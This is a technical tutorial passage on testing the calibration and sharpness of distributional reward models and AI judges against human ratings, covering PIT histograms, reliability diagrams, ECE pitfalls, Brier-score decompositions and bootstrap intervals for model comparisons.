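If a model is calibrated, the ratings people give look like random draws from its forecasts. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) compares many definitions of calibration and finds that the stricter ones are harder to test. An evaluator can therefore start with easy checks that some bad models will pass, then move on to stricter ones. Most of these checks average individual ratings over many responses, so small panels make the results noisier without biasing them.

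### Average frequencies

The simplest check compares the average predicted probability of each mark with the share of ratings at that mark. If a model gives 0 an average probability of 6% but 9% of ratings are 0, it underpredicts offence overall. The average should weight each forecast by the number of ratings its response received, because responses with more ratings count for more in the pooled share.

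A model can pass this check and still be wrong about every response. Suppose all raters give the same half of the responses a 4 and the other half a 0, and the model predicts the opposite each time. The average prediction and the average of the actual ratings are then both 50% for a 4 and 50% for a 0. Gneiting and colleagues describe a similar weather forecaster, who knows the state of the atmosphere but always reverses its sign.

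### The PIT histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) shows where each rating falls within its forecast. For a continuous outcome, the PIT value is the predicted probability of a result no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of these values lie between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat.

On a rating scale, only a few PIT values are possible, so the histogram is uneven even when the forecast is correct. If a model predicts probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the ratings 0 to 4, the only possible PIT values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. One remedy is to pick a random point in the observed rating's range. For a rating of 3, the range runs from 0.7, the probability of a 2 or lower, to 0.9, the probability of a 3 or lower. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends this randomised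 version, but its printed formula starts from the top of the range instead of the bottom, which can give values above 1.

In 2009, Claudia Czado, Tilmann Gneiting and Leonhard Held proposed a version without the randomness, which spreads each rating evenly over its range. With Pₖ as the predicted probability of a rating of k or lower, the part of a rating y that lies at or below u is

- 0 if u ≤ P(y−1)
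- (u − P(y−1)) / (P(y) − P(y−1)) if u is inside the range
- 1 if u ≥ P(y)

Averaging this over all the ratings gives a curve F̄(u). In a histogram with H bars, *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) gives the height of bar h as F̄(h/H) − F̄((h−1)/H). With ten bars, a rating of 3 adds half a rating to the bar from 0.7 to 0.8 and half to the bar from 0.8 to 0.9. A rating of 2 adds a quarter to each of the four bars between 0.3 and 0.7. If 20% of people give a 3 and 40% give a 2, as predicted, each of these bars gets 10% of the total.

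The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. The table shows the histogram's heights when the model predicts the same distribution for every response but people's ratings follow a different one. Each height is a mark's actual share divided by its predicted share, so a flat histogram has a height of 1 throughout.

| Actual shares of marks 0 to 4 | Height from 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | Shape |
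|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | U |
| 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | Hump |
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Upward slope |

A U-shaped histogram usually means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many ratings fall in their tails. A hump means they are too wide. An upward slope means people rate responses higher than the model predicts, and a downward slope means they rate them lower. Renumbering the marks from 1 to 5, or spacing them unevenly, doesn't change the histogram as long as their order stays the same.

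Meteorologists use a rank histogram to check the calibration of models that output samples. *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* (Baran and Lakatos, 2024) applies it to wind forecasts made from 52 computer runs. The observed wind speed can rank anywhere from 1st to 53rd among the runs, and a calibrated forecast makes every rank equally likely. A reward model with 32 draws has 33 possible ranks. A rating often ties with some of the draws, so the evaluator has to split its count evenly across the tied positions. If 20 draws are below the rating and five are equal to it, the rating adds a sixth of a count to each rank from 21 to 26.

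### Flat histograms that hide errors

Opposite errors can cancel out in a PIT histogram. Suppose a model predicts that jokes will get a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, but 30% of people give them a 0 and 70% give them a 1. For computer code it predicts a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, but 70% give a 3 and 30% give a 4. The model's predictions are too low for jokes and too high for code. If the test set has as many jokes as code samples, the lower half of the histogram contains 50% of the ratings, the average of 30% and 70%, and the histogram is flat. Comparing average predicted and actual frequencies reveals the problem, because the model predicts a 0 for 25% of ratings and only 15% are 0. Each check can catch errors that the other misses, so an evaluator needs both.

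The meteorologist Thomas Hamill first warned that a flat histogram can hide bad forecasts in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). In a version by Gneiting and colleagues, a chief forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of the PIT values differs from that of a flat histogram by at most 0.0032, and even 10,000 observations did not reveal the problem.

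Hamill also points out that errors in the means, as well as narrow forecasts, can produce a U-shaped histogram. If a model predicts the right amount of disagreement but centres half its forecasts too high and half too low, ratings pile up at both ends. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram without correcting the means. Pic and colleagues note that the histogram should also be flat within subsets chosen using information known before the outcome. If one half were jokes and the other code, separate histograms for each would slope in opposite directions and reveal both errors.

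### The spread check

The predicted variance should match, on average, the squared gap between the predicted mean and a person's rating:

average of σ² = average of (y − μ)²

Suppose a response's ratings have true mean m and true variance v, and the model predicts mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared gap between a rating and μ is then v + (m − μ)². If the forecast is right, the second term is zero and σ² equals v. If the mean is uncertain, a calibrated forecast needs a σ² large enough to cover both terms. For example, a model with an average predicted variance of 0.6 and an average squared gap of 1.2 is overconfident.

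The rating y must come from one person. If the model was trained or calibrated on the other ratings of the same response, y must be held out from that data. Comparing the forecast with the average of a panel's five independent ratings would make a perfect model appear to predict five times too much variance, because that average has only a fifth of the variance of one rating.

When a model outputs samples, its estimated variance must be corrected. The mean of m independent draws is itself uncertain, which raises the expected squared gap between that mean and a human rating from σ² to σ²(1 + 1/m). The evaluator should estimate the variance by dividing by m − 1 and then multiply it by (m + 1)/m, which raises it by 3% for 32 draws and 25% for four.

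*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) warns that this check is easy to misread if the forecasts have an overall bias. Suppose a model's predicted means are all one point too high, the true variance is 1 and the predicted variance is 2. The squared gap between the rating and the predicted mean averages 1 + 1² = 2. This equals the predicted variance, so the model passes even though its forecasts are too high and too wide. Comparing the average predicted mean with the average rating reveals the bias.

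Weather researchers sometimes subtract the variance of measurement errors from the squared gap, because they want to forecast the true temperature rather than the thermometer reading. A reward model is usually meant to predict the rating itself, including any inconsistency in how a person rates, so its evaluator doesn't need this correction. An evaluator who wants to forecast only careful ratings would need to remove the effect of careless ones.

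A model that predicts the same variance for every response can also pass. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) notes that agreement over all forecasts does not guarantee agreement within subsets, such as forecasts with a similar spread. The evaluator can sort responses by predicted variance, split them into perhaps five groups and repeat the comparison in each. If the squared gap is 1.2 in every group while the predicted variance rises from 0.4 to 2, the predicted variance does not indicate which responses people disagree on.

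### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram tests the predicted probability of an event, such as a rating of 1 or lower. It plots how often the event happened against the probability the model gave it. For a calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. A scale from 0 to 4 needs four diagrams, one each for ratings of at most 0, 1, 2 and 3.

A model that is calibrated at every step also passes the check of average frequencies. It can still fail the PIT check, as Resin and colleagues show with a constructed example, so the diagrams don't replace the PIT histogram.

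Most models rarely give the same probability twice, so evaluators traditionally group similar probabilities into bins. The choice of bins can change the result. Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% for six responses, and the event happens for the second, fifth and sixth. With two bins of equal width, the lower bin's average forecast and observed frequency are both 25%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. With three bins of equal width, the lowest has an average forecast of 20% but an observed frequency of 33%.

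Results on real data can be just as unstable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different diagrams. They had only 86 days of data, but they cite reports of similar instability in numerical measures of calibration with large datasets.

Bins can also hide errors. If an event happens 51% of the time after forecasts of 41% and 49% of the time after forecasts of 59%, a bin containing equal numbers of both has an average forecast and an observed frequency of 50%.

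Dimitriadis and colleagues replace fixed bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by sorting the cases by forecast and merging neighbours whenever the observed frequency would otherwise fall. In the six-response example, the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. A 0 follows the 1 in second place, so the algorithm merges the two into a frequency of 50%. The next 0 is below 50%, so the algorithm merges it too, and the frequency drops to 33%. The final curve is 0% for the first response, 33% for the next three and 100% for the last two. When a panel rates each response, the evaluator can replace each 0 or 1 with the share of raters who gave a 1 or lower, weighted by the number of raters.

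The merged groups act as bins, but the data determine their number and position. In the 41% and 59% example, the algorithm merges the two groups at 50%, and the diagram shows a flat line nine points from the diagonal at each end. The method assumes that the event never becomes less likely as the forecast rises, which is reasonable for any useful model.

Even a calibrated model's curve will not follow the diagonal exactly. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a consistency band by simulating outcomes many times as if the forecasts were correct, redrawing the curve each time and marking the range that contains 90% of the curves at each forecast. The simulation assumes that the cases are independent, but ratings of the same response often are not. For example, if five people rate each response with a 50% forecast, and all five like half of the responses and none like the rest, the forecasts are calibrated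 but the ratings of each response always agree. Simulating those ratings as five separate coin tosses would make the band too narrow. Using one randomly chosen rating per response avoids this.

Models that output few samples look overconfident in these diagrams even if they draw from the right distribution. Suppose that, for each response, 10% of people would give a rating of 0. By chance, 32 draws might contain no 0s, which gives a forecast of 0%, or six 0s, which gives a forecast of 19%. The observed frequency is 10% in both cases. More draws would bring the forecasts closer to 10%.

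*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends isotonic diagrams to means and quantiles, so an evaluator can plot people's average rating against the predicted mean. A simpler test for quantile models checks that no more than 90% of ratings are below the predicted 90% quantile and at least 90% are at or below it. Both conditions are needed when ratings are whole numbers, because many ratings can equal the quantile.

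### Calibration given the whole forecast

The strictest of these definitions takes all the responses that received exactly the same forecast and requires their ratings to follow that forecast. Resin and colleagues call this auto-calibration. A model can fail it even though its average frequencies, PIT histogram, spread and reliability diagrams for every step of the scale all look right. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of four kinds of response:

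| Response | Forecast | Actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 50% give 0, 50% give 1 | 70% give 0, 30% give 1 |
| Poem | 50% give 1, 50% give 4 | 70% give 1, 30% give 4 |
| Medical advice | 50% give 0, 50% give 3 | 30% give 0, 70% give 3 |
| Computer code | 50% give 3, 50% give 4 | 30% give 3, 70% give 4 |

Every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the model's average prediction for each of the marks 0, 1, 3 and 4 is 25%, which matches the share of ratings each mark gets. The PIT histogram is flat because half of all ratings fall on the lower of the two predicted marks. The predicted variances match the squared gaps between the ratings and the predicted mean, since both marks are equally far from that mean. The reliability diagrams for the four steps of the scale show no error either. For a rating of 1 or lower, for example, the model predicts 50% for both poems and medical advice,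 and the true figures of 70% and 30% average to 50%. Plotting people's average rating against the predicted mean would reveal this model's errors, because jokes average 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.5.

An evaluator can group responses with similar forecasts and, within each group, compare the average predicted share of each of the five marks with its observed share. Checking each distinct forecast separately would reveal the errors more directly, but there are rarely enough responses to do this. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 1,001 possible forecasts for five marks, so 3,000 responses would average about three per forecast. If the groups are too broad, however, errors in different forecasts can cancel out.

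Calibration is much easier to check for a predicted preference split than for a rating distribution. A preference split is a yes/no forecast, so it consists of a single probability, and one reliability diagram is enough to test its auto-calibration.

A model can pass even this check by predicting the same overall rating frequencies for every response, so an evaluator also needs to measure how well the forecasts distinguish between responses.

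### Response types and rater groups

A model should also be calibrated within each type of response. In the four-way example, an evaluator who checked only the jokes would find that 70% of people gave them a 0 when the model predicted 50%. The model's input includes the response, so it has the information to avoid consistently overrating jokes. Computer scientists call calibration within many overlapping subgroups multicalibration, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes as a strengthening of ordinary calibration.

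Calibration within rater groups has to be interpreted differently, because the model usually doesn't know who will rate a response. If 60% of women and 40% of men like a response, and the population is half women and half men, then 50% is the correct forecast for a random rater even though it is wrong for both groups. A gap between groups is a calibration error only if the model is meant to forecast each group's ratings. Reporting the gap is still useful, because it shows whose ratings the forecast represents least well.

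*Labels have Human Values* (2026) tests models that take raters' perspectives into account. It checks calibration separately for groups of raters with different values, at every step of an ordered scale, and fits a straight line to each group's reliability diagram. A slope below 1 means that the model is overconfident for that group. For example, the slope is 0.5 if 35% of the group's ratings are 1 or lower when the model predicts 20%, and 65% are 1 or lower when it predicts 80%. The paper reports how much the slopes vary between groups, which an average over all raters would hide.

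An overall calibration error can hide a large error in a small group. If the model's probabilities are off by 30 points for a type of response that makes up 2% of the test set, the average error rises by only 0.6 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore calculates the calibration error within each group and reports the worst one. But the smallest groups tend to have the largest errors by chance. With 100 independent ratings spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap of about 10 points between predicted and observed frequencies. An evaluator should choose the groups in advance, use fewer bins for small ones, and compare the worst gap with the worst gap a calibrated model would produce in groups of the same sizes.

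### Calibration error against the majority label

Machine learning papers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator takes the model's most probable answer for each item, calls its probability the confidence, and sorts the items into bins by confidence. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of items in the bin and N is the total. An answer usually counts as accurate if it matches the label that most annotators chose.

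*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that computing expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority answer penalizes correct forecasts. Suppose every item splits people 60/40. A perfect forecast has a confidence of 60%, but its most probable answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.40. A model that put 100% on the majority answer would have an ECE of zero, even though it gives no probability to the answer that 40% of people chose.

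The problem appears in the part of ChaosNLI that comes from an earlier dataset called SNLI. A forecast made from the 100 annotators' label shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained in the usual way. Softening RoBERTa's probabilities by a single factor, called temperature scaling, reduced its ECE to 0.03. But its average distance from the annotators' shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its forecasts were almost perfect than before.

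Kohli found that the two ways of measuring calibration can favour different models. All the models in the table started from the same language model, and Kohli tested them on 467 ChaosNLI items. For the last column, Kohli grouped the items by the predicted probability of each label and compared that probability with the average share of the 100 annotators who chose the label. Smoothing takes part of the weight off the majority label during training and spreads it evenly over all three labels.

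| Trained on | ECE against the majority label | Calibration error against human shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Majority label with 30% smoothing | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.098 | 0.031 |

When calibration error is measured against annotators' shares, the model trained on majority labels has almost three times the error of the model trained on those shares, even though its ECE is far lower. The advantage of training on shares over smoothing is less certain, since it beat the best smoothed model on this measure in six of nine combinations of random seeds and data splits. Smoothing can bring the average probabilities close to the human shares without the model learning which items divide people.

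Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with the total variation distance between the forecast and the human shares for each item, which is half the Manhattan distance. They call it a proper scoring rule, but with small panels it can give a wrong forecast a better score than the true one, as in the example where 20% scored better than the true 30%. This hardly matters with 100 annotators. The distance also measures more than calibration. If everyone likes half the responses and nobody likes the rest, a model that can't tell them apart and always predicts 50% is calibrated, but its distance from the human shares is 0.5 for every response.

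A smaller change is to keep ECE but count an answer as accurate if it matches the label of one randomly chosen annotator. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) does this and also reports the Brier and log scores. In the 60/40 example, the correct forecast's confidence and accuracy are now both 60%, so its ECE is zero. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that any AI judge that predicts the true preference split is calibrated in this sense. If a judge gives a single verdict, asking it the same question many times and counting its votes generally does not produce calibrated probabilities, because it was not trained to match the split.

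ECE tests only the probability given to the most probable answer. Resin and colleagues give an example with three categories in which the forecast is 40%, 30% and 30% and the true shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast for the first category is correct, so the ECE is zero, even though the second category is the most common. Sampling noise also raises ECE when it is computed from bins. With 1,000 independent ratings spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.03.

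### When the majority label is the right target

Majority-label ECE works well if people almost always agree, because the majority label then nearly matches the rating distribution. It can also be appropriate if each item has one true answer and the majority reliably finds it. With a question like 233 × 6,124, for example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time.

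If the raters are less reliable and the true answer isn't available, a majority vote may leave their errors in place or make them worse. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study this case for yes/no questions. Suppose half of a set of answers contain a factual error, and raters flag 40% of the answers with an error and 10% of those without one. A single rater flags 25% of the answers. If the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of three flags only 19%. A model that correctly predicted a 50% chance of an error would look badly miscalibrated against a single rater's labels, and worse against the majority vote.

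Hanada and Futami correct for this by subtracting the rate of false alarms and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

(0.25 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.50

which recovers the true share. They show how to estimate the two rates from three or more raters, or from two raters by also using the model's scores. The correction assumes that raters are equally likely to miss any error, whatever score the model gave the answer. This assumption fails if subtle errors fool both the raters and the model.

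A majority label is also the right outcome if a company decides by majority vote, for example by removing a response when at least two of three moderators object. But the probability that a majority objects differs from the share of people who object. If 60% of people would object to a response, a panel of three has a 65% chance of voting to remove it, and a panel of five has a 68% chance. The evaluator should convert the predicted share into the probability that a majority of the company's panel objects before calculating the ECE.

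## Measuring sharpness and comparing models

A model that can tell responses apart usually gives narrower forecasts than the overall rating frequencies. Sharpness measures how narrow they are.

### Measures of sharpness

The entropy of a forecast, −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, is 0 when all the probability is on one mark and 1.61 when five marks are equally likely. The variance, Σⱼ pⱼ(j − μ)², gives more weight to marks far from the mean. The width of a 90% interval is the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles, which a quantile model such as Dorka's QRM outputs directly. An evaluator who uses the RPS can also calculate Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ), the average RPS the forecast would get if it were correct. Lower values of all four measures indicate a sharper forecast.

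| Forecast for marks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Entropy | Variance | Width of 90% interval | Implied RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.03, 0, 0, 0, 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.12 |

Entropy ignores the order of the marks, so a split between 0 and 4 looks as sharp as a split between 2 and 3. The split between 0 and 4 has twice the variance of the uniform forecast, even though it rules out three of the five marks. In the last row, the interval width doesn't reflect the 3% of raters who would give a 0.

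None of these measures should count in a model's favour on its own, because a developer can improve them without learning anything about people's ratings. Suppose half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4. Changing the forecast from 50/50 to 80% for 4 and 20% for 0 lowers its entropy from 0.69 to 0.50 and its variance from 4 to 2.56. But the forecast is now wrong, and its expected RPS worsens from 1.00 to 1.36.

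The implied RPS is a quick check for this kind of false precision. A calibrated model's actual average RPS matches the average that its forecasts imply. If the forecasts imply 0.6 and the model scores 0.9, the forecasts are too narrow for their accuracy.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate a forecaster's calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. For a yes/no event, such as whether a person approves of a response, we can count the squared error for "yes" only, which halves Brier's original figure. Ratings with the same forecast form a group. Group k has a share wₖ of all the ratings, a forecast pₖ and an approval rate qₖ. The overall approval rate is q̄ = Σₖ wₖqₖ.

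*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in a few lines. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be strictly proper, the average score in group k is

(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The last term is the disagreement left within the group. Averaged over the groups, it equals the disagreement in the whole test set minus the part that the grouping explains:

Σₖ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = q̄(1 − q̄) − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)²

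Putting the two together gives

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because the term measures calibration error, so lower is better and zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate responses with different approval rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the ratings, so it is the same for every model.

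Suppose 90% of people approve of half the responses and 10% approve of the other half.

| Forecast for popular / unpopular responses | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

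Always forecasting 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores far worse than forecasting 100% or 0%, which is slightly overconfident. Forecasting 100% or 0% is the sharpest policy, but it scores worse than the correct forecasts of 90% and 10%. The forecasts in the last row are backwards for every response but still have full resolution, because resolution depends on how the forecasts group the responses, not on the numbers given to the groups. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) makes the same point with a classifier that has the highest possible resolution even though it always predicts the opposite of the truth. Evaluators who report resolution should therefore always report reliability too.

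The split also explains why forecasters aim for sharpness subject to calibration. If every forecast is correct for its group, pₖ equals qₖ, and the Brier score is the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ). Among calibrated models, the sharpest has the best score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) instead uses "sharpness" to mean the average of qₖ(1 − qₖ), which depends on the ratings as well as the forecasts. The two meanings agree only when the model is calibrated.

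If every response has a unique forecast and only one rating, each forecast's observed approval rate is 0% or 100%, and estimated resolution equals uncertainty however bad the model is. Grouping similar forecasts into bins avoids this, but chance differences between bins still inflate the estimates of both reliability and resolution. With 1,000 independent ratings in ten equal bins and 50% approval everywhere, both estimates are about 0.002 too high. These errors nearly cancel when the terms are combined, so the Brier score is unaffected.

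### The same split for other scores

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's result to every strictly proper score. The practical recipe is to compute three averages: the model's score S, its score after recalibration S_C, and the score S_R of a constant forecast of the overall frequencies. Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R

where the terms again stand for calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression for the recalibration. They applied the split to forecasts of solar flares. Under the log score, one forecaster's calibration error was infinite, while under the Brier score it was finite.

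For the RPS, the evaluator can split the score for each yes/no step of the scale and add up the results. Because this treats the steps separately, it can miss errors that cancel at every step, which then appear as lost resolution. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) similarly split the CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Their method uses the same isotonic approach, tests a stricter form of calibration than earlier versions did, and never gives a negative term.

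Kohli adapted Murphy's split to ChaosNLI. The score is the Brier distance between the forecast and the 100 annotators' label shares.

| Trained on | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.247 | 0.118 |
| Majority label with 30% smoothing | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.247 | 0.095 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.247 | 0.079 |

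Smoothing improved the score almost entirely through calibration. Training on the annotators' shares also improved resolution, but calibration accounts for about 70% of its lead over training on majority labels. The terms don't add up exactly because the forecasts within each bin differ slightly.

In this version of the split, the uncertainty term is the variation in label shares between items, so Kohli is wrong to describe it as irreducible disagreement. A model that predicted every item's shares exactly would have a resolution of 0.247 and a distance of zero. The best model therefore captured about 69% of the possible variation.

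### Entropy correlation

Entropy correlation tests whether a model can predict which responses divide raters, by comparing the entropy of each forecast with the entropy of the raters' answers. High resolution doesn't show this narrower ability. In the approval example, the forecasts of 90% and 10% separate the responses perfectly, but every response is equally divisive.

Kohli's smoothed models had entropy correlations of 0.45 to 0.49, about the same as the 0.49 of the model trained on majority labels. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label raised the correlation to 0.64. Rescaling that model's confidence with a single temperature after training improved its KL divergence from 0.135 to 0.127 but barely changed its entropy correlation, which was then 0.65.

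Resolution and entropy correlation can each be high when the other is low, although Kohli says that resolution measures exactly what entropy correlation captures. Suppose approval is 90% for one response, 70% for another and 50% for a third. A model that predicts 10%, 30% and 50% has an entropy correlation of 1, because swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change entropy, but it is wrong about which responses people like. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose entropies are all half the correct size can still get 1. Entropy correlation therefore measures one part of resolution and should supplement a proper score rather than replace it.

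Small panels further weaken the correlation between a model's uncertainty and annotators' disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.12 between model confidence and annotators' disagreement on Instagram comments, and model entropy was barely better than chance at identifying contested comments. Each comment had at most five labels, so the entropy of those labels is a poor estimate of the underlying disagreement, and even an excellent model would have had a low correlation.

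### When the lower calibration error belongs to the worse model

*Judging with Confidence* shows how relying on calibration error can make a comparison go wrong. The researchers used language models as judges that give the probability that one response is better than another. For one version, they applied temperature scaling to a finished judge's probabilities. For another, they trained the judge further by reinforcement learning, with the Brier score as the reward. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

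| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Squared error from label shares | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 81% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.084 | 81% |
| Brier-trained | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 87% |

An evaluator who looked only at the ECE would pick temperature scaling, although the Brier-trained judge has a much lower Brier score. Temperature scaling can't change which response the judge prefers or the order of its probabilities, so it can improve only reliability. The Brier-trained judge has a similar ECE, so its lower Brier score probably comes mostly from better resolution, which fits its higher agreement with the majority.

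The labels came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing personas such as a safety advocate, an arts critic or an everyday user. The experiment therefore shows how the metrics can disagree, but not how well either judge predicts people's preferences. The ECE and Brier score also use the majority of ten simulated labels and leave out ties. When the judges are scored against the label shares instead, the Brier-trained judge's lead shrinks from 23% to 9%. The reversal also didn't occur on Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model, where the Brier-trained judge did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.102 against 0.153.

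### Skill scores and reference forecasts

A Brier score of 0.09 means little until one knows how well a simple forecast would do on the same ratings. A skill score makes that comparison:

skill = 1 − S / S_ref

where S is the model's average score and S_ref is the average score of the reference forecast. A skill of 0 means that the model is no better than the reference, and a negative skill means that it is worse. In the approval example, with a constant 50% as the reference, the correct forecasts have a skill of 0.64, the overconfident ones 0.60 and the reversed ones −1.92.

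If the reference forecast is the overall frequency, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. Skill is then (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, where reliability is the calibration error. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses this form to show the trade-off between resolution and reliability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes that a useful forecast must have more resolution than calibration error.

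The highest achievable skill is usually below 1. In the approval example it is 0.64, because nobody can predict which raters will be in the 10% minority. Measuring distance from the true approval rates instead removes this limit and raises the overconfident forecasts' skill from 0.60 to 0.94. The two versions rank the forecasts in the same order, but evaluators should state which one they report.

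The overall frequencies are an easy reference to beat if a test set mixes very different tasks. Suppose people approve of 80% of coding answers and 40% of jokes, and each makes up half the test set. A model that always predicts the task's approval rate has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for a constant prediction of 60%. Its skill is 0.17, even though it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones within either task. Using each task's frequencies as the reference would reduce its skill to zero.

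A stronger baseline tests whether the predicted distribution adds anything to a single score. The evaluator can sort responses by an ordinary reward model's score, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and use each group's average rating frequencies as the prediction for every response in it. A distributional model that can't score better than this baseline has learned nothing useful about disagreement beyond what the single score implies.

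Reference frequencies should come from separate ratings from the same population. Frequencies taken from the test set fit its chance variation, so they are slightly too hard to beat. The evaluator should divide the model's average score by the reference's average score, rather than compute skill for each response and average the results. The reference's score can be close to zero on a response that nearly everyone rates 4, and dividing by it could let that one response dominate the average.

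### Intervals for the difference between two models

When two models are tested on the same ratings, their scores tend to be correlated, because an unusual rating worsens both. The evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's for each rating and calculate an interval for the average difference. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap ignores the correlation and so loses precision. If the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the paired difference is less than a third of what it would be if each model had its own independent test set.

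The differences are not independent of each other, however. Responses to the same prompt tend to favour the same model, and so do ratings from the same person. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts with eight ratings each, all from different people, and each of 40 raters gives 200 ratings. If the score differences have a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt and only 0.02 within a rater, the variance of the average is larger than for independent ratings by a factor of

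1 + 7 × 0.3 + 199 × 0.02 = 7.1

The 8,000 ratings then carry about as much information as 1,130 independent ones. Raters contribute more to the increase than prompts do, even though ratings from the same person are only very weakly correlated, because each person gave so many.

A bootstrap can allow for both kinds of clustering:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains, and keep every response and rating attached to each.
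2. Separately draw raters at random with replacement.
3. Weight each score difference by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn, and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

This method tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. It is of little use with only a handful of raters. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) resampled prompts or source documents but not raters. In their SummEval tests, the same three experts rated every summary, so the intervals cover how the result might change with new articles but not with different raters.

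Bisharat and colleagues split their Instagram data into ten parts for cross-validation, keeping all the comments on a post in the same part, and bootstrapped the ten differences between models. This allows for clustering by post, although the ten results aren't fully independent because the training sets overlap. They couldn't have clustered by rater because the data don't record who gave each label.

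An interval based on test ratings applies only to the two trained models being compared. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires repeated training runs, because random starting points can change the result. Bisharat and colleagues retrained their main pair of models with five random seeds, and the same method did better each time.

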